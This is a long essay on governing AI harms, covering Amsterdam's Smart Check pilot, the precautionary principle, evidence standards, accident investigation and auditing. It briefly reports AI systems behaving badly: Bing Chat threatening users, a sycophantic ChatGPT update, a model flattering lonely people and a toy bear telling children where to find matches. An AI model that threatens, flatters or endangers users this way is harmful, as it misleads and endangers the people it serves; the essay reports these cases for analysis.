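Amsterdam had already removed the variables from Smart Check that a careful reader would object to. Whether the system would still discriminate depended on how 15 innocuous-looking facts combined across thousands of people, which a team can't work out from a list of variables. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that you can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. She is right about systems like Smart Check, if "determine" means measure. But Rotterdam's system was bad enough that someone could have rejected it without measuring anything.

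### Technology as a social experiment

Amsterdam's officials called off Smart Check because they had set it up as something that could fail. Ibo van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) proposes that society treat new technologies in general this way, by regarding the introduction of each one as an experiment on society and asking whether the experiment is acceptable. Van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that the common practice of judging a new technology by trying to predict its social consequences cannot deal with the unknowns in social change.

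Van de Poel builds his conditions on the principles medical researchers use for experiments on people: do no harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, which applies his framework to AI at work, notes that he adds a principle of responsibility. The organisers should expose few people at first and widen the exposure in deliberate steps as they learn, so that mistakes stay small, and they have to be able to stop. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which applies the approach to biofuels, adds that the learning should be moral as well as technical, because people find out what their values require when they see them applied. Amsterdam's officials learned in this way that "treat everyone fairly" could mean several incompatible things.

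By these standards the city did some things well. It had stated what would count as success, it began with a run that affected nobody, and it stopped when the results were bad. It did much worse on autonomy. A person who needs money for rent can't decline to take part in a welfare experiment, and the body representing such people had asked the city not to run it. The elected city council learned of the pilot only the month it was due to start. On justice, the experiment had the same weakness as the hypothetical search of every claimant's records, because much of the saving would have gone to people it did not screen.

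Widening exposure in small steps reveals only large faults. With the same assumed rates as before, a pilot would need about 4,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a 22% gap between men and women. Smart Check's pilot would have had to run for seven or eight months instead of three, and the model would have wrongly flagged over 600 people in that time. By this estimate, de Koning's request for another year was statistically sensible, but it would have exposed more welfare applicants to being wrongly flagged.

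The city might have done less harm by repeating its first step. Staff could have run the reweighted model silently on new applications while caseworkers kept making the decisions, and investigators could have re-examined the applications it selected without consequences for anyone. This would probably have exposed the reversed bias before it affected any applicant. It would still have raised an ethical problem, because strangers would have gone through people's finances to test a computer program.

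Some philosophers doubt that "experiment" is the right word. In a laboratory, researchers control the conditions and change one thing at a time. *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a collection on experiments and new technologies, reports Peter Kroes's argument that control loses its usual meaning when the experiment takes place in society. Amsterdam, for example, could not hold its applicants constant between 2021 and 2023. The word can also make an organisation seem more rigorous than it is, if it has set no criteria for stopping and has nothing to compare its results with. Companies that learn from successive releases, an approach known as iterative deployment, may or may not meet van de Poel's conditions.

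Even a careful experiment finds only the harms that appear at its scale and while it runs. A trial of the hiring program at one employer could not reveal that the program shuts carers out of a whole trade, because that happens only after most employers have adopted it. By then, many of them will have dismissed the recruiters who used to read applications.

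## When to act before harm is proven

Preventing a harm that no trial can reveal requires acting without proof. Collingridge's dilemma is that by the time a technology's harms are clear, the technology is often hard to change, so waiting for proof can mean acting too late. But acting on every suspicion would also stop programs that would have done no harm, and some that would have helped.

The precautionary principle is the best-known guide to deciding when to act before harm is proven. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, when officials were dealing with acid rain and a polluted North Sea. It now has more than twenty definitions, and a person can sensibly accept one and reject another.

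### Rio and Wingspread

Governments adopted the weak form of the principle at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government can still decline to act because the damage would be slight or because the measure costs too much for what it achieves. The principle does not assign the burden of proof. In the same declaration, governments agreed to assess the environmental impact of proposed activities and to write laws compensating victims of pollution, so they did not see precaution as a substitute for dealing with harm afterwards.

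The strong form of the precautionary principle comes from a meeting that the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American group, held at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in January 1998. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement does not mention cost. Whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. The statement also calls for the people who might be affected to take part in the decision, and for them to consider every alternative, including doing nothing.

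The burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove its case. Suppose a company wants to sell landlords a program that screens tenants, and neither the company nor its critics can show whether it is biased. The company may sell the program if the critics bear the burden, but not if the company does. A rule about the burden of proof must also set how much evidence is enough, which the Wingspread participants did not do. Some campaigners have demanded evidence that the damage will not occur. No company could meet that standard for a screening program, because testing cannot show that the program will never treat a family unfairly.

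Both texts are about health and the environment. To apply them to AI ethics, someone has to decide that unfairly refusing a person a home, for example, counts as the kind of damage that calls for precaution. An analyst makes the same decision when listing losses.

### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that people sometimes have to act without proof, but he criticizes the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which an unproven threat is enough to forbid an option. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. He finds the strong form "literally paralyzing" because it would forbid inaction, strict regulation and everything in between.

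Amsterdam's choice about Smart Check shows how the strong form of the precautionary principle can forbid every option when each one might cause harm. The program might have discriminated against welfare applicants, which counts against using it. But the city had also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which counts against leaving the screening to them. If the city stopped screening applications altogether, it might lose money that it needed for people in real need.

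In practice, officials invoke precaution and still reach decisions. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, which makes the same objection, Congress and the American courts have built a notion of precaution into some important rules without using the term. People can probably act on the strong form only because they consider some risks and ignore others. Opponents of Smart Check would consider the risks of the program, while its supporters would consider the risks of relying on caseworkers.

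### Replies to Sunstein

Noah Sachs, another legal scholar, thinks Sunstein has misread the strong form. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, he argues that the main point of shifting the burden of proof is to tell firms they must research the risks of their products before harm occurs. He denies that the principle requires removing all risk or ignoring trade-offs.

This reading suits the talking toys well. A consumer group discovered what the Kumma bear would tell children only after the bear had gone on sale. If FoloToy had borne the burden of proof, it would have had to do that testing itself before selling the bear, and a child loses little if a bear reaches the shops three months late. The sepsis tool is a harder case, because infants may die during the months of testing. A regulator who considers those deaths when deciding how much testing to demand is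 no longer paralysed, but she is weighing the harms of delay much as Sunstein would want.

Shifting the burden of proof also favours whatever people already do. Amsterdam had to show that Smart Check was fair before using it, while its caseworkers had been screening applications for years without having to show that they were fair. A fairer rule would require the same evidence for both.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids the paralysis by applying the precautionary principle only under certain conditions. He borrows these from John Rawls, who thought they made it reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option already gives them, and face other options that could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, since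 otherwise anyone could block anything by imagining a catastrophe.

The talking bear comes close to meeting these conditions. Its maker doesn't know how often it will tell a child where to find matches, a fire could kill her, and she loses little if her bear sings but can't chat. The sepsis tool doesn't meet them, because using it could save an infant's life. Gardiner's version therefore gives different advice about two products that are equally hard to predict. It gives little guidance on many ethical hazards, though. A benefits program that wrongly refuses a few people a year does serious harm, but officials and applicants will probably disagree about whether that outcome is one nobody could accept. People who fear that advanced AI could escape human control can argue more plausibly that the conditions are met, but those who expect it to cure diseases will deny that they care little about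 the gains.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, keeps a wider principle and instead requires it to be consistent. The version of the principle that supports a precaution, with its standard of evidence and its idea of serious harm, must not also forbid that precaution. Among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the cheaper ones. In Amsterdam, a low standard of evidence would have counted against both the program and the caseworkers. A high standard would have counted mainly against the caseworkers, since their bias had been measured and the model's results before the pilot had looked better. Neither standard supports letting the caseworkers carry on as before, which is what the city did. The principle might support correcting their bias, or running the model beside them without acting on its results.

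Steel's test requires people to apply the same standard of evidence to the risks they fear and the remedy they favour, but it doesn't specify what that standard should be.

### Blocking what is safe and admitting what is harmful

Opponents of precaution have their own principle, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, calls the innovation principle. It holds that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, so governments should clear the way for them and add guardrails where necessary. An argument from decision theory shows that the weak forms of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible, so a single regulator could follow both, though advocates on both sides often treat them as rivals.

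A regulator who decides on a new product can make two mistakes. She can block a safe product or admit a harmful one. Suppose she bases the decision on a test. Harmful products tend to do worse on it than safe ones, but the results overlap, so a stricter pass mark blocks more safe products and a looser one admits more harmful products. Signal detection theory, which deals with decisions made on noisy evidence, gives the pass mark with the lowest expected cost. The regulator should block a product if its test result is more than *k* times as likely to come from a harmful product as from a safe one, where

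*k* = (chance of safe ÷ chance of harmful) × (cost of blocking a safe product ÷ cost of admitting a harmful one).

Suppose that one product in ten is harmful, that blocking a safe one causes a loss of 10 units, and that admitting a harmful one causes a loss of 200. Then *k* is 9 × 0.05, or 0.45. The regulator should block a product even if its result is twice as likely for a safe product as for a harmful one, because admitting a harmful product causes 20 times the loss of blocking a safe one.

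The principles emerge when one error is much worse than the other. If admitting a harmful product causes a loss of 200,000 units instead of 200, the regulator should block the product unless the test result is more than 2,000 times as likely to come from a safe one. Few tests are that decisive, so she may as well block it at once, which is the weak precautionary principle. If admitting a harmful product causes a loss of 1 unit and blocking a safe one causes a loss of 1,000, she should admit the product unless the result is 9,000 times as likely to come from a harmful one. She may as well admit it at once, which is the weak innovation principle. In the large area between these extremes, she should decide based on the test result, and she has reason to wait for a better test.

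Nobody can judge whether precaution is justified without knowing the specific measure, because different measures have different drawbacks. Banning chatbots from toys and requiring a filter on them are responses to the same danger, but if the danger turns out to be imaginary, the ban's drawbacks will have been far greater than the filter's. Any dangers the measure creates also count as drawbacks, such as a filter stopping a toy bear from answering a child who says that someone is hurting her.

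The argument also helps explain why debates about AI polarise. If the regulator's tests were uninformative, her decision would depend entirely on her estimates of the odds and the losses. With the original numbers, the expected loss is 20 units (a tenth of 200) from admitting a product and 9 from blocking it, so she would block everything. Someone who put the harm at 50 units instead of 200 would expect to lose 5 by admitting and 9 by blocking, and so would admit everything. People who don't trust the available tests are in the same position, so new test results won't resolve their disagreement.

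The strong forms don't fit the theory because they treat one mistake as infinitely bad. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify deceiving a child will not give the deception the number that the formula requires. The argument therefore reconciles only people who are willing to trade harms against benefits, while many disputes in AI ethics are about whether any benefit could justify a particular harm. Even people who accept such trades may never agree on the figures.

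Governments can also limit the scale of a release. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a new product on real customers for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Mistakes then do less damage, so the regulator has time to learn before deciding. Nobody can list all the possible uses of a general-purpose model, so nobody can estimate the damage its mistakes could do. Sandboxes therefore seem better suited to a particular application, such as a program for insurance claims.

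### When a check is worth the delay

Companies face this choice as well as regulators. For example, a company about to release a program that ranks applicants for social housing might suspect a fault. It could run a check that would certainly find the fault if it exists, but the delay would cause a loss of 10 units. If the company releases the program without checking, there is a probability *p* that the fault exists and causes 200 units of harm, a fraction *r* of which people can later repair.

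Without the check, the expected unrepaired harm is 200 × *p* × (1 − *r*). The check is worth doing when this exceeds 10, which means *p* is greater than 0.05 ÷ (1 − *r*).

| Share of the harm that people can repair | The check pays if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Half | 10% |
| Four fifths | 25% |
| Nine tenths | 50% |
| Nineteen twentieths | Never |

If none of the harm can be repaired, a one-in-twenty chance of a fault is enough to justify the check. If nine tenths of it can be repaired, the company should check only when a fault is more likely than not. This supports the Rio wording's focus on irreversible damage and Collingridge's advice to prefer mistakes that people can correct. The thresholds in the table are also a reason to treat products from the same company differently. A fault that publishes applicants' medical records does harm that is almost impossible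 to undo, while one that puts their letters in the wrong order is easy to fix.

Some releases are hard to repair whatever the fault. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. If the model has a dangerous fault, the developer can publish a better version, but people who want the old one will keep it.

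The company will rarely know *p*. Suppose its engineers can say only that the chance of a fault is between 2% and 30%, and that people could repair half of the harm. The threshold is 10%, which is inside that range, so the calculation does not settle whether to check. If the true chance is 2%, checking prevents a loss of 2 units but causes a loss of 10, so the company wastes 8. If the true chance is 30%, skipping the check avoids a loss of 10 units but causes a loss of 30, so society loses 20. Someone who wants to avoid the larger mistake will check. If people could repair nine tenths of the harm, even a 30% chance would not justify the delay, and the company could release the program without a better estimate of *p*.

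The example overstates the case for checking by assuming that the check always finds the fault. Real checks can miss faults, as Amsterdam's tests did when they missed a bias that later appeared in the pilot. If the check found the fault only half the time, the thresholds would double, and with nine tenths of the harm repairable the check would never be worth doing. On the other hand, *r* has to be the share of the harm that people actually repair, which may be much smaller than the share they could repair. The Dutch student-grant algorithm ran for 11 years, and nobody could compensate the students it treated unfairly until somebody noticed. A realistic *r* will often be low, which strengthens the case for checking.

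The calculation leaves out who bears the harm. The company bears all 10 units of loss from the delay, but it may suffer only a twentieth of the unrepaired harm, perhaps through lost customers. Its expected benefit from checking is then 10 × *p* × (1 − *r*), which can never be more than 10. Even if the company were certain that the fault exists, it would gain nothing by checking. The public has reason to want the check, but the company is the one that can run it. This seems a better argument for putting the burden of proof on companies than any general preference for caution.

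The sum also doesn't show how the harm is spread among applicants. It can be the same whether 200 people each wait slightly longer or one family loses its home. "Nine tenths repaired" can mean that everyone gets back most of what they lost, or that nine families get back everything and the tenth gets nothing. The tenth is likely to be the family that can't write a letter of complaint in Dutch. If the program is better than the present method, delaying it may harm applicants too.

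### Critics of precaution in AI

In 2019, ITIF argued in a report that the precautionary principle undermines progress in AI in ten ways. According to the report, policies based on the principle treat AI as too dangerous to allow at all, without proof of safety, or without strict regulation. The effects it lists include slower and more expensive development, lower quality, higher prices, less economic growth and a weaker position against China.

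Many of these ten describe the same loss, since AI that takes longer to build will usually be more expensive and offer people less choice. That loss is real, and the housing program example includes it as the 10 units. But ITIF doesn't estimate the harm that precaution might prevent, so a reader can't tell whether the loss is too large. ITIF also uses the strong definition of the precautionary principle, which requires the company to prove that a product will do no harm. A government following the Rio wording could reject that requirement and still require a cheap test.

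Daniel Castro, who co-wrote the report, said that "speculative concerns" should not hold back the "concrete benefits" of AI. Before release, though, the benefits are usually speculative too. Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check, for example, did not produce most of the benefits the city had hoped for. ITIF's proposals are more useful than its contrast between concerns and benefits. It recommends pilot programmes, algorithmic accountability and the same performance standards for AI as for people. Amsterdam took similar steps when it piloted Smart Check and compared it with caseworkers.

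The American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, made a narrower complaint in September 2024. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* argues that rules that sort AI applications by risk, such as the EU's AI Act, fit generative models such as ChatGPT badly. Regulators based these rules on the precautionary principle and designed them for an earlier kind of AI, which finds patterns in large sets of data. The paper argues that governments would do better to regulate specific applications case by case.

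AEI's example of precaution is drug approval. A company tests a medicine in the laboratory and then on people, must show that it is acceptably safe, and keeps watching for side effects after approval. That works because a medicine has a stated purpose and a dose. Khlaaf addresses the lack of a stated purpose in chatbots by proposing that makers fix their intended use in advance. Case-by-case regulation has a gap because one model can supply a toy, a tutor and a dating app. If the model tends to flatter lonely people, three regulators will each see a small problem in their own field, and none will be responsible for the model. AEI's proposal still doesn't require regulators to wait for harm. A toy regulator could require the maker of a talking bear to test what it says to children before selling it.

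### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote their assessment for governments that have to make decisions before the evidence is clear. They describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues take no position on which policies to adopt.

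Early rules could easily entrench a bad measure. A legislature worried about biased welfare programs might forbid developers to use data on gender and nationality. Amsterdam's developers left both out of Smart Check, and the model still wrongly flagged some groups more than others. The city could not have discovered this if a law had also stopped it from holding these data for testing.

The dilemma is harder for some harms than for others. The 2026 assessment covers only risks from the most capable systems, so it leaves out bias and privacy, which the previous year's edition included. There is plenty of evidence that AI can cause harm in those two areas, but policymakers lack evidence about particular products, which the makers could often collect. For newer harms, even the general evidence is thin. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and a small share show signs of growing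 loneliness and less social contact. Policymakers may have to wait years to learn whether the apps make people lonely or whether people who are becoming lonely turn to the apps.

Companies have sometimes acted before harm was proven. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. Precaution is much easier to agree on when there is an option like this between banning a technology and releasing it as it is.

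### How much evidence policy should wait for

Researchers who accept the dilemma still disagree about what to do in the meantime. In 2024, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that the risks behind any "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. It also called for research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

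Comparing AI with existing tools is sensible, but the result depends on whose tools the analyst considers. An adult learns nothing new by asking a chatbot where people keep matches, but a five-year-old who can't yet type into a search engine may first learn this from a chatbot in her teddy bear.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence favours action on some harms over others, because the available evidence is skewed. Companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing an account of the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can easily train a model not to make openly hostile remarks about a group, but the subtler associations that remain are harder to detect. A record without accidents can also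 falsely reassure people, as the space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful flights did before its crew died on the tenth.

Casper and colleagues also see a resemblance between calls for more evidence and the campaigns in which tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by insisting on more research. They object that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had ties to AI companies that it didn't disclose. Such ties are a good reason to examine an argument closely, and the failure to disclose them is a fair complaint. But neither shows that the argument is wrong, and some people ask for more evidence because the evidence is poor.

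The more persuasive part of their case is a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation governs how they go about it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, including registering the most advanced models, reporting on their effects after release, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

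In the housing example, a process rule narrows the range of *p* with little delay. Casper and colleagues say that registration would at worst cause some companies unnecessary paperwork, which is hard to dispute. Independent risk assessments cost more. One defence is that large developers have already promised them, but that doesn't help a small developer. A government can also use process rules as an excuse to put off substantive ones, since it can always ask for another report.

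The two sides have moved close together on what to do now. Bommasani and several of his co-authors have since argued that governments should act even while evidence is lacking. They want policymakers to encourage testing before release, make large AI companies tell the public more about their safety practices, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They acknowledge that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by researchers from around the world, similarly supports more transparency from frontier AI companies and more reporting that generates evidence.

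They still differ over committal policy, partly because they disagree about what counts as evidence. In medicine, evidence usually means the results of trials or observations of patients. Economists also accept forecasts from theory, and governments set interest rates and taxes partly on that basis. A hazard analysis is closer to the economist's forecast. It can show how a benefits program would come to refuse people wrongly and why nobody would notice, but not how often this would happen. A policymaker who accepts only observed harm will give the analysis no weight before release. One who accepts a credible account of how the harm would occur can act on it, but would need some way to discount the implausible scenarios that hazard analyses also contain. A credible account is probably enough to justify cheap safeguards, but usually not a ban, unless the harm would be both grave and impossible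 to repair.

Most of these proposals also target developers of the most advanced models. Neither Smart Check nor the student-grant algorithm would have appeared in a register of frontier systems, though both harmed or could have harmed people nobody was watching over.

Companies can have a legal reason to avoid hazard analysis. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may count against them in a later lawsuit. A list of ethical hazards is a much longer record of the same kind. If a company makes one and leaves a hazard in the design, its opponents can use the list against it, while a competitor that never looked can say that it didn't know. The competitor's advantage would disappear if the law required every developer to assess and document its risks, and let courts compare one developer's records with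 another's.

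## How harms are handled after release

Even a careful check before release can miss faults, as happened in Amsterdam, and many products get no careful check at all. Somebody has to notice the harm, find out why it happened, fix the fault and help the people who were hurt. Safety engineers have long experience with this work, and ethicists may find it easier to copy than hazard analysis because the harm has already happened.

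### Root causes and CAST

The simplest way to investigate an accident is root-cause analysis. An investigator asks why the accident happened, then why that happened, and continues until she reaches something the organisation can correct. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because two boxes look alike, and they look alike because the hospital changed supplier without telling the ward. Warning wards about new packaging would protect other patients as well.

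The result depends on where the investigator stops. If she stops at the nurse, the hospital retrains one person and leaves the two boxes on the shelf. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls the belief that every accident has one root cause "root cause seduction." The belief gives people an illusion of control, and they usually settle on an operator's mistake or a broken part. They correct that symptom but not the process that produced it, and the same accident happens again. Hindsight also misleads investigators. Once they know the outcome, an ignored warning sign looks obvious, even if the person who ignored it had seen the same sign on a hundred days when nothing went wrong.

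CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for avoiding these traps. It uses the same model of accidents as STPA, but starts from a loss that has occurred:

1. The analyst records the loss, the hazard that led to it and the constraint that should have prevented it.
2. She draws the control structure as it stood at the time, from the operators up to managers and regulators.
3. For each controller, she asks what it was responsible for, what it did, what it believed, and why its action made sense at the time.
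4. She looks for problems that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication, financial pressure or safeguards that wore away over the years.
5. She recommends changes, gives each one an owner, and checks later whether they worked.

Asking why an action made sense keeps the analyst from stopping at "she was careless". Hardly anyone means to have an accident, so there is usually a reason for the action, often one that a manager can change.

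### The Uber crash

The causes an investigation finds depend on how far it goes, as the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe shows. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and at each change it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been before, so it never predicted that she was crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. They had also programmed it not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe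 but not prevent it. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

An investigator looking for a root cause would soon reach the operator's phone. Prosecutors did too, and they charged the operator with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. Kroll and colleagues describe people in this position as "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, because they absorb the blame for a whole system much as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

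The safety board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also examined why she was alone in a car that could not stop itself. A CAST analyst could sort the board's findings like this.

| Controller | Responsibility | What went wrong | Why it made sense at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Brake for people in the road | It could not predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, and it held back hard braking | Its designers expected false alarms and relied on the operator |
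| Operator | Watch the road and take over | She watched her phone | People stop paying attention to automation that seldom fails |
| Supervisors | Make sure operators watched | They rarely looked at video from the cameras inside the cars | They mostly checked after someone reported a problem, and nobody had reported her |
| Managers | Control the risks of testing | They removed the second operator and switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking | A new tablet had simplified the second person's job; the two sets of radar might interfere |

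Each row suggests a different repair, and only one of them concerns the operator.

Uber's staff already knew about the hazard. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and they had trained with motorised dummies that did the same. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, yet the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Managers also knew that operators used their phones. In roughly the ten months before the crash, they caught 18 operators doing so, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But the division had no formal safety plan or safety department, and the head of operations was also the safety manager, with no experience in safety management. An analyst who spent a morning with the drivers would probably have identified both hazards.

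People noticed the harm within minutes, and Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. In a simulation, software from six months later braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash. Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the death. The cars drove a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, each with two operators, the Volvo's braking switched on, and a camera that raised an alert when the driver looked away.

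The lesson spread less well outside the company. The NTSB asked the federal road-safety regulator to require developers to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate them. It also asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators, noting that the state had not developed such a process in the 20 months since the crash. Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber’s Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing* reported that the investigators also blamed weak federal and state oversight. But the NTSB can only make recommendations. In 2021 the federal regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. These reports supply evidence after a crash, but the order doesn't require anyone to assess the hazards beforehand.

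### Why aviation learned from its crashes

Aviation's safety record is the strongest argument for learning from harm. Flying became very safe partly because investigators spent decades recovering wreckage, working out what had happened and telling every airline.

Kroll and colleagues mention a mid-air collision in which a central question was whether pilots must obey an automatic warning device. The best-known crash of this kind happened over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in July 2002. Two converging aircraft each carried a device that tells pilots to climb or descend. A Russian airliner's device told its crew to climb while the air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo jet, also descended, as their device instructed. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. International rules had not made clear whether the device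 or the controller took priority, and the International Civil Aviation Organization later rewrote them so that pilots follow the device.

A HAZOP team could have found this hazard by asking what would happen if the controller's instruction were the OPPOSITE of the device's. But it would have been one line among hundreds, and someone would have had to argue that it deserved attention, which was no longer necessary after the Überlingen collision. The same case also shows the weakness of learning from accidents. Seventeen months earlier, two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed the controller's instruction instead of the device's, and the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. The rule was still unclear when the aircraft collided over Germany.

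Air crash investigators have advantages that most people studying ethical harm lack. Crashes are hard to overlook, recorders preserve what the pilots and machines did, and a regulator can order changes to every aircraft of the same type. People can also talk to investigators with less fear, because the NTSB does not assign blame and American law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. When a family loses a benefit because of a bad score, by contrast, the harm is easy to overlook, and the official who knows why it happened may be the person a lawsuit would name.

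### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch parents whom officials wrongly accused of fraud noticed the harm at once. From 2013 the tax authority used a program to score childcare benefit applications by risk, and the Dutch data protection authority later found that one of the program's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with high scores. If a parent could not document part of what she had paid for childcare, officials commonly demanded the whole year's benefit back, so a parent who had received €15,000 and could not account for €300 might owe €15,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

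As with Rotterdam's algorithm, someone reading the list of inputs could have objected without a pilot. A clerk could also have calculated what the repayment rule would do to a low-income family.

A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up the cases of parents who had used the same childcare agency. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and members of parliament learned of the memo only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. Journalists and two members of parliament kept pressing until the highest administrative court changed its position in 2019. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The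 court had changed its position about five years after the first families lost their benefits, and compensation took longer still.

The delay happened less because reports were lacking than because nobody with authority considered the families' complaints together. Each family appealed alone, and to a judge each looked like a family with incomplete paperwork. The accounts also didn't separate money recovered from honest parents from money recovered from cheats, so the figures would have looked like success to managers.

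Even within the Netherlands, public bodies applied the lesson unevenly. Amsterdam's officials applied it when they built Smart Check, but the agency that pays student grants kept using its risk scores until 2023, more than two years after the Dutch government had resigned over a similar practice.

The scandal is hard to reconcile with the view that society can wait for harms to appear and then correct them. The families lost their homes and savings before the lesson was learned, and none of them had agreed to that. Many ethical harms are also much smaller for each person, which makes them harder to notice. In *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond describe harm to society that begins as a small harm to individuals. One teenager who feels worse about her body after an evening on social media will not report an incident, and a doctor who sees her has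 no reason to suspect an algorithm. If the same thing happens to millions of teenagers every day, the total harm is very large, but there is no single event to investigate.

### Auditing systems that people already use

Outside auditors can look for harm that nobody has reported. If they can't see inside a system, they can send it cases that differ in only one respect, such as loan applications identical except for the applicant's sex. If they have its past decisions, they can compare those decisions with what happened later.

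Some organisations don't compare predictions with outcomes even when doing so would cost little. AI as Normal Technology's *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* describes a tool that Toronto used to decide when public beaches were safe for swimming. Its developer claimed over 90% accuracy. But the beaches stayed open on most days when the water was unsafe, and the tool did worse than the old method of testing the water for bacteria. City officials never checked the tool's performance during the summer.

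The developer's claim can be true even though the tool failed. Suppose the water is unsafe on 10 days out of 100. A tool that declares it safe every day is 90% accurate but misses every dangerous day. A city would have discovered this if it had asked for one more figure, the share of unsafe days the tool had caught.

Hospitals had the same problem with a sepsis prediction program sold by Epic, a medical records software company. Hundreds of hospitals were using it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the program against their own hospital's records. It missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alarms for 18% of all patients. A product already in use had both of the hazards that were hypothetical for the Dutch sepsis tool, missed infections and tired staff.

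Auditing can change products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three companies' programs could tell whether a face was a man's or a woman's. Microsoft's program was wrong about 21% of darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for this group had fallen to about 2%, and the other two companies had also improved. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, was wrong about 31% of darker-skinned women. A year of publicity about this fault had apparently not led Amazon to correct it. PIRG's publicity about talking toys had a similarly uneven effect.

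Einarsson and colleagues suggest a way around this. They compare AI audits to the work of Underwriters Laboratories, an American body that tests electrical products. It can't ban products, but manufacturers seek its mark because customers look for it. A mark might also work for AI products that people choose for themselves. People don't choose the program that scores their benefit claims, though, so the pressure would have to come from the government office that buys it.

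### Releasing, watching and rolling back

Software companies can correct a product far faster than aircraft makers can. In iterative deployment, a company releases a new version, watches how it behaves in use, and repairs or withdraws it if something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for updating ChatGPT. Staff run the candidate model on sets of test questions, and experienced employees do "vibe checks", talking to the model and judging how it feels. Safety tests, which can block a launch, focus mostly on direct harm by malicious users. The company then runs an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old version. If the results look good, the company releases the model to everyone and monitors the early signs.

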